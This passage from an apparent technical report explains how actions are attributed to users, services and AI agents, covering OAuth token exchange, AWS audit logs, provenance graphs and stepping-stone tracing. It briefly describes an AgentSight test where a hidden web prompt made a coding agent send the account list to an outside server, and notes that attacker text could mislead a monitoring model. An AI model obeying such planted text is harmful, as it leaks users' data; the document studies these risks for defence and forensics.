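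With proof of possession, a token works only for a client that holds a matching private key. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key secret, and the issuer puts a digest of the public key into the token. The client must then sign something with the private key each time it uses the token. In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth version of this scheme, the client signs the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't make a new request with it, because the log doesn't contain the private key.

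This protects against a copied token but not a copied key. AWS tools sign requests instead of sending their secret key, so an eavesdropper can't learn the key. But a thief who copies the file that contains the key can sign requests just as Alice can. Alice could keep the key in a chip that never releases it, but other programs on her laptop might still be able to get the chip to sign. A valid signature therefore shows only that the request came from someone or something able to use the key. On Alice's laptop, that could be Alice, the agent or the build script.

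### Kerberos: one service calling another in a user's name

Many company networks use Kerberos, which has a central server called the key distribution centre. When Alice logs in, the centre gives her laptop a ticket for requesting other tickets. If she opens the company's expenses website, the laptop requests a ticket for that site. The ticket contains her name and a temporary key, encrypted so that only the website's server can read them. The laptop must also send the current time, encrypted with the same temporary key, so a stolen ticket is useless without that key.

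The expenses website now needs Alice's records from a database. It could log in to the database under its own service account, but the database would then have no record that the request was for Alice, and the website would have to work out which records she may see. A mistake would make it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. In an older Kerberos method, the laptop forwards a login ticket to the website, which can then request tickets for almost any service as Alice. An attacker who took over the website could read her email.

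Constrained delegation, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Server 2003, limits the services that the website can reach in her name.

1. Alice's laptop presents her ticket to the website.
2. The website sends this ticket to the key distribution centre as evidence and requests a ticket for the database in Alice's name.
3. The centre checks whether an administrator has listed the database as a permitted target for the website.
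4. If so, the centre issues a database ticket with Alice as the client.
5. The website presents the new ticket, and the database applies Alice's permissions.

Since Windows Server 2012, the list can belong to the database instead, so whoever manages the data can decide which websites may call the database on a user's behalf.

For access decisions, this is impersonation, because the database treats the caller as Alice. But in Windows, the ticket can list the services that passed the request on, and the logon event on the database's machine has a field for them called "Transited Services". An investigator can learn from that field that the website was involved.

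Another option, protocol transition, weakens the evidence about Alice. When someone signs in to the website without Kerberos, for example through a password form, the website has no ticket from them to use as evidence. Protocol transition lets it get one by giving the centre only the user's name. The centre relies on the website's claim that the user signed in. Administrators can exempt sensitive accounts, but if Alice's isn't exempt, an attacker who controls the website can make her name appear in the database's log even when she hasn't signed in.

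### Token exchange: impersonation and delegation in OAuth

OAuth, the usual standard for letting an app call a web service without the user's password, has a similar problem when one service calls another. The app gets a token from an authorisation server, which handles the sign-in. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones et al., 2020) defines how a service can exchange a token it has received for one that works at the next service.

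The service sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person the request is for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act for that person. The authorisation server then issues a new token for either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token identifies only that person, so the next service can't distinguish the caller from them. A delegation token also contains an "act" claim, a named piece of information that identifies the actor.

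Suppose Alice's agent calls a clean-up service, which then calls the storage server. If both exchanges use delegation, the storage server might receive a token with these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://storage.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-service",
    "act": {
      "sub": "alice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the authorisation server that issued the token and the server meant to receive it. The subject is Alice. The outer "act" claim identifies the clean-up service as the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. A real token would also have an expiry time, and usually a scope that limits what the holder may do.

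The storage server may use the identities of Alice and the clean-up service to decide whether to delete the bucket. For example, it could refuse because the clean-up service may remove files but not buckets. It must not use the agent's identity for this decision, because earlier actors under RFC 8693 "remain informational only" (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). A storage owner who wants to stop agents from deleting buckets therefore can't enforce that rule with the inner claim, but the authorisation server could enforce it one step earlier, when the clean-up service asks to exchange the agent's token.

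The inner claim is still useful to an investigator because the authorisation server signs the whole token, so the clean-up service can't later remove or replace the agent's name. But this signature shows only that the authorisation server accepted these identities. The agent hasn't signed anything that the storage server can check.

A chain of actors may also be incomplete. Prasad and colleagues point out that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the chain across several exchanges. One authorisation server might copy the earlier actors into a new token, while another might leave them out. A service that exchanges tokens twice can appear twice in a row, because the standard doesn't specify whether to merge the entries. The number of actors in a token therefore doesn't reliably show how many programs handled the request. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile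 for Delegation*, adds that existing standards don't represent actors consistently across different types of token. Both documents are early drafts that propose remedies.

The "act" claim also doesn't prove that Alice consented. RFC 8693 has a separate claim, "may_act", which identifies a party allowed to act for the subject. It is the closest thing in the standard to the signed delegation in Lampson and colleagues' logic, but the authorisation server, not Alice, signs it. The server can also allow an exchange on other grounds, such as a company policy that Alice has never read.

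### Workload identity names the service

The storage server can rely on the clean-up service's name only if the service can prove which program it is. Workload identity gives a running service or job, called a workload, a way to do this. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity. It gives each workload a short-lived credential and a name written like a web address, such as spiffe://example.com/cleanup.

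In SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, a workload gets this credential through a helper program on the same machine. This avoids using a password, which somebody would have to store where the workload could read it.

1. The workload connects to the helper through a Unix socket.
2. The helper gets the workload's process number and UID from the kernel. It can also look up the program file's digest or the labels of the container.
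3. It compares these details with rules that an administrator has registered.
4. If they match a rule, the workload receives a credential with the corresponding name.

In this case, the process labels from earlier sections affect what a remote server learns only because a trusted program has translated them into a credential. As in Taos, the server has to trust the machine that identifies the program. A SPIFFE credential is either a certificate, which requires the caller to prove it holds the matching private key, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed tokens, which works for anyone who has it.

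AWS introduced its own version as a preview in late 2026. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that it can tell apart agents that share one set of permissions, and that administrators can attribute actions in the AWS log to individual workloads. A Taiwanese news report, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), reports that a JWT lasts at most one hour and a certificate lasts 12 hours by default. The preview covers Amazon's Kubernetes service, which runs containers, and AgentCore, its service for running agents. Alice's agent runs on her laptop, so it wouldn't get one of these identities.

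A SPIFFE name identifies only the program calling the storage server. To learn whom the program claims to be working for, the server needs a second credential, such as a token with Alice as its subject.

### Alice's deletion in the AWS log

Suppose the deleted bucket was on AWS, where Alice's saved key belongs to her user account. Her cloud tool took on a role that other people may also use. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a role has no permanent password or key. Instead, AWS gives each caller temporary credentials, which normally expire after an hour.

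CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, adds a "userIdentity" element to each event, as described in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. When Alice makes a request with her own key, the element contains the type "IAMUser" and her user name. After she assumes a role, the type is "AssumedRole", and the element contains the role's name followed by a session name. The caller chooses the session name, and if Alice hasn't set one, her tool will probably generate a meaningless one from a number. The entry for the deletion could therefore lack her name.

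An investigator can trace the deletion to Alice by finding the event in which somebody assumed the role. Both events contain the ID of the temporary key that AWS issued. In Alice's case this takes two log entries. It takes more if one role leads to another, and the earlier entries may be in another company's AWS account. AWS gives an example on its news blog of a request from a role called BusinessAnalytics, where finding the user requires additional work. Real organisations have hundreds of users and thousands of groups, so AWS had good reason to put the user's identity into the entry itself.

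### Source identity and "on behalf of"

In 2021, AWS added an attribute called source identity, a piece of text such as a user name or email address. The caller or the company's login system supplies it when someone assumes a role, and CloudTrail includes it in the events from that session. Red Canary, a security company, explains that it persists if the user moves from one role to another, even if they don't specify it again. The user can't change it during the session. With this attribute, the deletion entry would have included "alice", and nobody would have needed to trace the temporary key.

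The text is only as reliable as the process that sets it. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* recommends configuring the company's identity provider, the system where employees sign in, to supply the text, and training users to supply it themselves where necessary. If users can choose any text, Alice could enter "bob". An administrator can prevent this by writing a rule that accepts only the caller's own user name.

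Trusted identity propagation, which AWS introduced in 2023, takes the user's identity from a sign-in. According to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview*, it adds "identity context" to a role to identify the user requesting access, and passes this context to other AWS services. AWS explains on its security blog how this can work with a command-line tool. For Alice, the steps would be as follows.

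1. The tool opens her browser, and she signs in with her employer's identity provider.
2. The tool receives a signed token from the provider and uses it to assume an ordinary role.
3. Under that role, it exchanges the provider's token for one from IAM Identity Center, the AWS directory of a company's users.
4. It uses the second token to start a new role session that includes Alice's identity.
5. It calls AWS services with the credentials for this session.

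CloudTrail records Alice's user ID from the directory in an "onBehalfOf" element, next to the role. Unlike an OAuth impersonation token, the entry keeps the two identities separate. Not every AWS service logs this element.

AWS services can also use this identity to decide what each person may see. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* explains that one older form of the context only let services log the user, while the form it now recommends also lets them make access decisions. For example, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker notebooks now support trusted identity propagation* (2026) reports that analysts who used to share one broad role can now each see only the tables, columns and rows that their own permissions allow. CloudTrail also records which analyst used the data.

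The "on behalf of" entry still depends on how Alice's laptop handles the credentials. If the tool saves them after she signs in, the build script can use them later without prompting her again. The entry for the deletion would then contain Alice's ID because she had signed in that morning, even if she was at lunch when the script ran.

### What the late-2026 version adds

In November 2026, AWS extended trusted identity propagation to include more details from a company's own identity provider. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows a CloudTrail event with the new fields. The event's "onBehalfOf" element identifies the provider and gives the provider's name for the user, "aidan". A new element, "transactionContext", contains other claims the provider put in its token. The event comes from a demonstration that detects coding agents on a laptop, so these claims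 include the agent's name, its session number and the laptop's serial number.

The provider can add other kinds of claim. According to Steele, AWS's examples were an automated software build and a risk score. Administrators can write access rules based on the claims, so a role might allow a deletion from a managed laptop but refuse the same request from an unknown device.

The deletion entry in Alice's case could contain different information depending on what her employer had set up.

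| Setup | Identity in the entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | The role and a session name | The caller chooses the session name |
| Source identity | The role and the text "alice" | The caller or the identity provider |
| Trusted identity propagation, 2023 version | The role and Alice's ID in the AWS directory | Her sign-in |
| Trusted identity propagation, 2026 version | The role, Alice's name at the identity provider and other claims | The identity provider |

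AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025) explains that when an outside company acts through temporary access to a customer's account, a separate field, "invokedByDelegate", contains the company's AWS account ID. The customer can tell these actions apart from those of its own staff, but has to ask the company which employee or program was responsible.

### Every intermediary has to pass the identity on

All these mechanisms can lose Alice's identity if one program along the way doesn't forward it. If the clean-up service calls storage under its own role instead of exchanging her token, the request may succeed and produce a valid log entry. The entry will contain the service's identity, with nothing to show that Alice's is missing.

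This can easily happen when a request leaves AWS. The AWS news blog shows a sample token that a program can use to log in to an outside service. The token's subject is a role called MyAppRole. AWS can add tags and session details to the token, but a service that checks only the subject can identify the role, not the person using it.

On 29 November 2026, AWS announced a preview of IAM Credential Broker, which is meant to carry the user's identity across this boundary. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, a Japanese news report, explains that an agent can reach services such as Salesforce or Snowflake with only the permissions of the user it works for. The outside service can then check and log requests under that user's name. The user approves the access once, and the broker then renews the tokens in the background. This is convenient for long jobs,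 but an approval Alice gave in March is weak evidence that she wanted a particular request in June.

Some intermediaries forward only part of the identity. *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a method for AI agents in which an employee's token includes their department, and a database returns only that department's records. This can keep a salesperson out of the finance data even if someone manipulates the agent. But if the database receives only the department, its log can't distinguish Alice from her colleagues in sales. For document searches in the same system, the application layer enforces the restriction, so AWS recommends separate document stores for companies that need stricter isolation.

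Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, expects large companies to have agents on several clouds and platforms at once. She told Observer that she didn't think the industry had fully worked out how to govern them together (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I. Agents*, 2026).

A complete chain also depends on the issuers of the credentials. AWS's *Using trusted identity propagation with customer managed applications* describes how an outside application can pass a user's identity to AWS. If the user signs in elsewhere, AWS has to trust the authorisation server that issued the token. It can check the server's signature, but not whether Alice was the person who signed in. Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can create valid tokens for people who never signed in. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key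 to do this and read email at more than 20 organisations.

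## Can system logs rebuild the chain of cause and effect?

The storage provider's log can tie the deletion to a credential and a network address, but the events that led to the request happened on Alice's laptop. The process labels there identify each program's account and parent. They don't show what a program had read before it acted, and in Alice's case a line in a file of notes may have mattered as much as any parent process. A provenance graph adds this information by recording which processes, files and connections influenced which others.

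### From system calls to a graph

A program has to make a system call whenever it starts another program, opens a file or uses the network. Software that records these calls can turn them into a graph. Each process, file and network connection becomes a node, and each call becomes an edge that points in the direction influence could travel. When one process starts another, the edge runs from parent to child. When a process writes to a file or sends data over a connection, the edge runs from the process to that file or connection. Reading or receiving data creates an edge in the opposite direction.

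Here is a shortened, invented log of Alice's day. Git is a tool that copies a team's shared files between computers.

| No. | Time | From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:03:10 | Alice's shell | Agent | Start |
| 2 | 10:15:22 | Git | Notes file | Write |
| 3 | 14:31:20 | Terminal | Agent | Read |
| 4 | 14:31:40 | Notes file | Agent | Read |
| 5 | 14:32:03 | Model connection | Agent | Receive |
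| 6 | 14:32:03 | Agent | New shell | Start |
| 7 | 14:32:04 | New shell | Build script | Start |
| 8 | 14:32:06 | Build script | Cloud tool | Start |
| 9 | 14:32:06 | Saved cloud key | Cloud tool | Read |
| 10 | 14:32:08 | Licence file | Agent | Read |
| 11 | 14:32:09 | Cloud tool | Storage connection | Send |
| 12 | 14:32:15 | Agent | Summary file | Write |

In event 3, the agent receives the request Alice typed. Event 5 is a reply from the language model, which runs on its provider's servers.

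In *Backtracking Intrusions*, King and Chen explain how to trace such a list backwards. An investigator gives their 2003 tool, BackTracker, a "detection point", which is something known to be wrong, such as an altered file. On Alice's laptop, this would be the storage connection in event 11, which the investigator can find from the time and address in the provider's log.

BackTracker reads the log backward. If an event affected something already in the graph, and did so early enough to matter, BackTracker adds the event's source to the graph.

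1. Event 12 came after the deletion, so BackTracker ignores it.
2. Event 11 adds the cloud tool. From here on, only what reached the cloud tool before 14:32:09 counts.
3. Event 10 affected the agent, which isn't in the graph yet, so BackTracker ignores it.
4. Events 9 and 8 add the saved key and the build script.
5. Events 7 and 6 add the new shell and the agent.
6. Events 5, 4 and 3 add the model connection, the notes file and the terminal.
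7. Events 2 and 1 add Git and Alice's original shell.

Ten of the twelve events remain. The agent read the licence file five seconds after starting the new shell, so the file can't have influenced that decision. A list of parent processes would have contained only events 1, 6, 7 and 8. The graph also contains the notes and the program that brought them to the laptop.

### BackTracker on real break-ins

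King and Chen tested BackTracker on a honeypot, a machine they deliberately left open to attack. They analysed three real attacks and one they staged.

On 12 March 2003 they noticed that something had altered the machine's login program. The log for those 24 hours contained about 1.2 million events, even counting repeated events between the same two objects only once. Tracing back from the login program reduced this to 9,825 events, which was still too many to read. They then filtered out files that no process had changed, small helper programs, and a few files that almost every login session reads and writes, such as the shell's command history. This left 28 events.

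The remaining graph showed that an attacker had broken in through the web server and downloaded a package of attack tools. Some time later, one of the researchers logged in, noticed the suspicious file and ran it out of curiosity. The file then replaced the login program. The account on the process that did the damage would have pointed to the researcher, but the graph linked the file back to the attacker's download.

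Recording all this slowed a heavily loaded machine by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of data a day. Building the graph took less than 20 seconds for each real attack, but almost three hours for the staged one, which King and Chen had hidden among about 56 million other events.

Some chains of events leave no complete trail on the machine. If an intruder steals a password, sends it to himself and logs in with it a week later, BackTracker can trace later damage back to that login but can't connect the login to the theft, because the link between them is in the intruder's memory. An intruder can also read files that innocent programs have written, so that those programs appear in BackTracker's graph as possible causes.

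Tracing forwards to find everything an attack affected is harder still. If an intruder changes the password file, everyone who later logs in reads it, and every file they then change counts as possibly contaminated.

### Dependency explosion

A graph of processes works well when each process does one job and exits. But many programs stay open for days, and the kernel doesn't record which of their inputs led to which output.

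Suppose Alice keeps her mail program open all week. She opens 100 messages, one after another, and saves the attachment from each before opening the next. Each attachment came from one message, so there are 100 true links. Judging only by the system calls, the first attachment could depend on one message, the second on two, and the last on all 100. The number of possible links is therefore

1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050

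and 98% of them are false. Researchers call this dependency explosion. It gets worse when one long-running program passes its output to another, because everything the first program has read may then appear behind everything the second one writes.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a staged attack. A user had a mail program and the Firefox browser open for 29 minutes, received 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email linked to a malicious page, from which the user downloaded and ran a harmful program. An investigator who traced that program backwards reached Firefox, and from there more than 200 network connections, any of which could have been the source.

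Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have wrongly identified a connection to Google as the source. Firefox had passed the job of writing the file to a separate thread, and 21 harmless connections showed activity before the file appeared on the disk.

### Splitting a process into units of work

Lee and colleagues' remedy, BEEP, divides a process into smaller units. They noticed that long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop, waiting for something to happen, dealing with it and waiting again. One pass through the loop usually handles one email, web request or keystroke, so BEEP treats each pass as a unit. The researchers found this structure in all 94 programs they examined, from web servers to text editors.

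BEEP works without a program's source code. It runs the program on some typical tasks and looks for outer loops that contain input or output. It then modifies the program to log the start and end of each pass through those loops.

One job can involve several units. In the web server Apache, one thread accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and another thread takes it out and answers it. BEEP therefore looks for memory belonging to a single job that one unit writes and another reads. It ignores memory that every unit uses, such as a visitor counter, because that memory would link every job to every other.

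| Test | Edges from the ordinary log | Edges with BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful program downloaded through an email link | 354 | 23 |
| Damage after a break-in through a file server | 2,135 | 4 |
| Secret copied from one file to another | 51 | 6 |
| Average for 100 files from one day's use | 786 | 67 |

In the third test, an employee opened three secret files in a text editor, copied text from one of them into a web page, and downloaded the page at home. In the ordinary graph, any of the three files could have leaked through any of 38 connections. BEEP's graph contained one secret file and the employee's home address.

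The modified programs ran less than 1.4% slower. Their logs grew by about 12% on average, though Firefox's grew by 37%. This overhead is low, but there is less evidence that the graphs are accurate. Lee and colleagues staged the three attacks, so they knew the right answer. For the other 100 files, they compared only the sizes of the graphs, which doesn't show whether the smaller graphs kept the true links.

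BEEP could lose a true link if the relevant feature of a program never ran during training. The researchers repeated the training for five programs with fewer tasks and got nearly the same results. *MPI* (2017) still says that complete and correct training is very difficult. It instead divides programs according to annotations that mark their high-level tasks, and reports cleaner graphs with less overhead than BEEP.

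Neither approach fits an AI agent easily. An agent also works in a loop, sending text to the model, receiving a reply and carrying out a command. But agents normally send the conversation so far with every request, so something the agent read in the morning may affect a command it runs in the afternoon. Many links that would be false for a mail program could be real for an agent, and a tool that removed them might remove the link to a command's real cause.

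### Whole-system recorders

BackTracker left out events that an attacker could hardly use, such as changes to a file's access time. Whole-system recorders are designed to record everything from startup to shutdown. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) describes one called CamFlow. It is a Linux Security Module, so the kernel calls its code whenever a process tries to use a file, a connection or another kernel object. CamFlow's code runs after the other security checks, so it doesn't record accesses that those checks refused.

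Such recorders are hard to maintain. Two of CamFlow's designers had helped build earlier ones but gave up on them because they couldn't keep them up to date with new versions of Linux. They hoped the standard kernel would eventually include CamFlow. CamFlow's project page describes it as a separate module that can run alongside others, such as SELinux.

A complete record soon contains circles. If Alice's agent reads the notes and then edits them, for example, each has influenced the other. CamFlow avoids circles by creating a new version of a node whenever information flows into it. The first version of the notes influences the second version of the agent, which influences the second version of the notes. Like the times in BackTracker's log, the versions prevent a later event from counting as the cause of an earlier one.

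CamFlow doesn't solve dependency explosion. Pasquier and colleagues acknowledge that in a record of system calls, every output depends on all earlier inputs, unless the program adds more detailed records. If two processes share memory, the kernel doesn't detect each use of it, so CamFlow treats anything that reaches one of the processes as possibly having reached the shared memory.

The standard that CamFlow follows has three kinds of node. Entities are things such as files, activities are usually processes, and "agents" are the people or organisations on whose behalf the activities happen. The requester would seem to belong in the last category, but at this level the recorder has only users and groups to put there, so everything from Alice's coding agent to the cloud tool would be linked to Alice.

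### Marking what an AI agent touches

Provenance tracking for AI agents has to cover work that continues after the agent has finished. An agent may write a file that an unrelated program uses a minute later, and the two programs may have no recent common parent to reveal the connection. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows such chains with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe.

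Agent-Warden puts a mark on the agent's process and passes it on by four rules.

- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it.
- A process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
- A parent gets the mark when a marked child exits.

If τ is 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one, an event that carries influence from u to v changes v's value like this:

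τ(v) ← τ(v) ∨ τ(u)

The sign ∨ means "or", so v has the mark afterwards if either of them had it before. Renaming a file doesn't remove its mark. Agent-Warden also logs each event as an edge, so an investigator can later see how a mark spread.

Cui and colleagues tested one scripted scenario, in which an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and had another program rename it. A monitoring script unrelated to the agent then started a program that read the renamed file. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an agent application reports about itself, could not follow the file after it left the application. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two types of computer. In a separate speed test, it slowed the machines by 0.2% to 3.5%.

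The 120 successes show that the software reliably applies its rules to a chain the researchers had planned in advance, but not how often it would mark something the agent hadn't really influenced. The rules make such errors likely. Suppose Alice's agent exits and returns her to the shell from which she started it. Under the fourth rule, the shell gets the mark, and so does every command she types there afterwards. The third rule marks her editor once she opens a file that the agent wrote, so by the end of the day the mark might cover most of her own work.

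Cui and colleagues chose the fourth rule knowingly, to avoid losing track of programs that run for only a few milliseconds. They also list several things that Agent-Warden misses:

- It doesn't track data that passes through pipes, network connections or shared memory, or through files that a program accesses as if they were memory.
- It loses the marks on files when the computer restarts, and sometimes when memory runs short.
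- If a child's original parent has already exited, the mark may go to a service manager such as systemd.

On Alice's laptop, the new shell, the build script and the cloud tool would all inherit the agent's mark. The request that deleted the bucket went over the network, so Agent-Warden wouldn't record it. The design also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the kernel, which is doubtful if Alice lets it use sudo without a password.

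### Joining the model's words to the kernel's events

By design, Agent-Warden ignores what the user and the model wrote. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to connect that text to the agent's actions with *AgentSight*, which also uses eBPF. The agent encrypts its messages to the model's provider, so AgentSight attaches to the encryption library's send and receive functions and copies the text while it is readable. The resulting transcript doesn't depend on the agent's own logging.

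AgentSight then links the model's replies to kernel events in three ways. It tracks the agent's child processes and their descendants. It looks for events that occur within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply. It compares the text of a reply with the details of later system calls, such as file names, web addresses and commands. A second language model is used to check whether the actions in the combined record fit the task.

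In the main security test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions pointed to a web page, where a hidden prompt got the agent to send the computer's list of accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. In other tests, AgentSight helped identify an agent that kept repeating a failed web search, and showed where six cooperating agents were blocking one another.

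AgentSight slowed three typical coding tasks by 2.9% on average. But its evaluation consists of case studies with only one attack and no error rate, so it doesn't show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The second model reads the attacker's text, which could in principle mislead it too.

The three signals together are evidence of a causal link but don't prove it, although Zheng and colleagues claim that they "definitively establish causal relationships". In Lee and colleagues' example, the connection nearest in time was the wrong one, and an agent that runs several jobs at once could cause similar confusion. A textual match is better evidence. If the model's reply contains the command for running the build script with its "clean" option, and a shell starts with that command a moment later, the reply almost certainly caused it.

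The match is weaker later in Alice's chain. The command to delete the bucket was in the script, so it may not have appeared in the model's reply. The deletion also came about six seconds after the reply, well outside the time window. Only the process ancestry from the agent to the cloud tool still connects the reply and the deletion. This shows that the agent's command led to the deletion, but not that the model "chose" to delete anything.

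### Scoring activity on company computers

Many companies run endpoint detection software rather than research prototypes in their kernels. This software records processes, file changes and network connections on employees' computers. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026), a May post by a security consultancy, proposes using these records to separate a person's actions from an agent's. Its example combines Microsoft Defender with Claude Cowork, an agent that operates programs on the user's desktop.

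Defender has no field that marks an action as an AI's, and the agent works under the user's account and session. The consultancy therefore scores each action and sorts the results into five bands.

| Score | Band | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | Direct AI, local | The agent's own program performed the action |
| 80–100 | Direct AI, network | An AI process contacted an AI company or Microsoft 365 |
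| 50–79 | AI-mediated | Another program acted on a file that the agent had just used |
| 30–49 | Weak | There are some signs, but too few for a confident attribution |
| Below 30 | Background | Software updates and other routine activity |

The middle band contains the difficult cases. When Cowork edits a document by operating Word, Word changes the file, so the log entry looks the same as if Alice had typed the words herself. The line of descent may not help either, because she could have opened Word before the agent started using it. The scoring model checks for a file that the agent recently read, the same user session, and a short gap between the agent's activity and the edit.

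Alice could easily produce all three signs herself. If the agent summarises a report and she opens it straight away to correct a figure, her correction could count as AI-mediated.

This is the consultancy's own model, and its post reports no error rate. A score of 75 therefore doesn't mean the agent was responsible in 75% of such cases. Even a fairly accurate test could mislead if agents made only a small share of the edits. If an agent made 50 out of 1,000 edits, and the test correctly classified 90% of both the agent's edits and the human ones, it would flag 45 of the agent's edits and 95 of the human ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged edits would be human.

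Security Risk Advisors points out that employees could use AI agents as an excuse for an unprofessional email or a deleted database. A score in the middle band would be poor grounds for accepting or rejecting such an excuse. The consultancy recommends the method as a starting point, and it seems reasonable for deciding which events to examine first.

### Descent, influence and the requester

The edges in a provenance graph differ in how strong they are as evidence. An edge for the start of a process is strong evidence, because the kernel created the child in response to the parent's system call. If the kernel is intact and the log is complete, the log on Alice's laptop is enough to establish that her agent started the shell from which the cloud tool descended. An edge for a read shows only that the data could have influenced the process, since the agent may have read the notes and not used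 them.

A missing path can be more informative because it can rule out a cause. If the agent had never read the notes, or anything derived from them, the line about the "clean" option couldn't have prompted its command. But an investigator can rule it out only if the recorder covers every route by which the text might have reached the agent.

The graph does not show who requested the deletion. Before Alice's agent started the new shell, it had received data from the terminal, the notes file and the model connection. The graph would have the same nodes and edges whether Alice typed "delete the old bucket" or a stranger planted that line in the notes. With the text that AgentSight captures, an investigator could at least read what Alice typed. That text would not resolve the hardest case, in which she typed "tidy" and the notes contained the suggestion to delete the bucket, because finding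 out whether a passage induced an action requires tests on the model itself.

An approval recorded at the time would be better evidence of what Alice wanted. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that links each action to the permission, and any human approval, that allowed it. If Alice had approved a request that named the bucket, the record would show that someone at her keyboard had agreed to the deletion. Zhang cautions that an administrator with direct access to the database could alter these records.

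## How is an action traced across machines and organisations?

The provenance graph of Alice's laptop ends at a network connection, because the recorder covers only one machine. To trace the action further, an investigator needs records from the next machine, which may belong to a stranger, a foreign company or the attacker. An organisation that suffers an intrusion has to start with whatever its own systems recorded.

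### What the victim can see

When someone breaks into a server over the internet, the server's logs usually contain a network address, an account name and the time of each action.

The IP address a server sees for a connection is normally genuine, because the server has to send its replies there. But it belongs to the last machine in the chain, and it doesn't reliably identify even that machine. An address specifies where the network should deliver data, not which device is there, and networks reassign addresses as devices come and go. The internet provider may know which customer had the address at the time, but it often keeps those records only for a limited period.

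The account name identifies the credential's owner, but most credentials work for anyone who presents them. Timing can suggest whether the actor is a program or a person, but not which one. Thousands of commands in one night point to a program, while long daily breaks may point to a person who sleeps.

In Alice's case, the cloud provider's log contains the address of her laptop. If a stranger had logged in to the laptop from another country and run the cloud tool on it, the provider's entry for the deletion could be identical. Only records from the laptop or the network around it would show the stranger's connection.

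### Stepping stones

An intruder may reach a victim's computer through intermediate machines, which security researchers call stepping stones. For example, an intruder might log in from computer A to computer B, from B to C, and from C to the victim, D. The log on D contains only C's address. To trace the intruder back to A, an investigator has to ask C's owner who was connected at that moment, and then ask B's owner the same question. Either owner may refuse or may have deleted the logs, and an intruder who controlled the machine could also have deleted them.

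In 1995, Stuart Staniford-Chen and Todd Heberlein proposed a way to find the chain without relying on the logs of B and C. If the intruder types "ls" to list files, those two letters travel along every connection from A to D, and the reply travels back. A monitor on the network can compute a small summary of each connection's traffic, which they called a thumbprint. If a connection into C and a connection out of C have matching thumbprints for the same period, they probably belong to the same chain. Monitors have to start collecting thumbprints before the attack, at enough points on the network to catch both connections.

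This comparison does not work on encrypted connections. Secure remote-login programs use a different key for each connection, so the same two letters become different data on each one.

Zhang and Paxson's *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000) uses timing to link the connections in a chain of logins. Encryption hides what a person types but not when they type it. Someone at a keyboard pauses between commands to read the results and think, and each pause appears on every connection in the chain at almost the same moment. A monitor on a site's internet link looks for an incoming and an outgoing connection whose pauses coincide.

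In their algorithm, a connection is idle once it has carried no data for half a second. Two idle periods match if they end within 80 milliseconds of each other. If connection X has N(X) idle periods, connection Y has N(Y), and M of them match, the monitor flags the pair when

M / min(N(X), N(Y)) ≥ 0.3

An invented example shows why 30% is enough. Suppose two unrelated people each pause 100 times in 40 minutes, or about once every 24 seconds. When one person's pause ends, one of the other person's pauses must end within a 0.16-second window to match, and the chance of that is about 0.16/24, or 0.7%. On average, fewer than one pause in 100 would match by accident, far below the 30 required. In a real chain, most of the pauses should match.

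Zhang and Paxson tested the algorithm on recorded internet traffic from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, and found that it performed quite well. They also found that many users at large sites routinely go through stepping stones for legitimate reasons. An employee might log in to an office computer from home and connect from there to a machine elsewhere. A correct match therefore isn't evidence of an attack, and each site needs a policy on which chains to allow.

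Automated traffic is a more basic problem because the algorithm relies on the pauses in a person's typing. A program that sends data continuously has no pauses to compare, and two unrelated programs that both become active at the start of each minute could match many times by accident. An intruder can also add random delays or meaningless packets at each stepping stone. *Inter-Packet Delay Based Correlation for Tracing Encrypted Connections Through Stepping Stones* (Wang, Reeves and Wu, 2002) compares the delays between individual packets instead of longer pauses, but this also works only if the timing is preserved along the way.

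The stepping stone's operating system could supply better evidence by labelling each process with the incoming connection that led to it, and logging that label whenever the process opens an outgoing connection. This would avoid guessing from content or timing, but every machine in the chain would have to do it, including those an intruder has taken over.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

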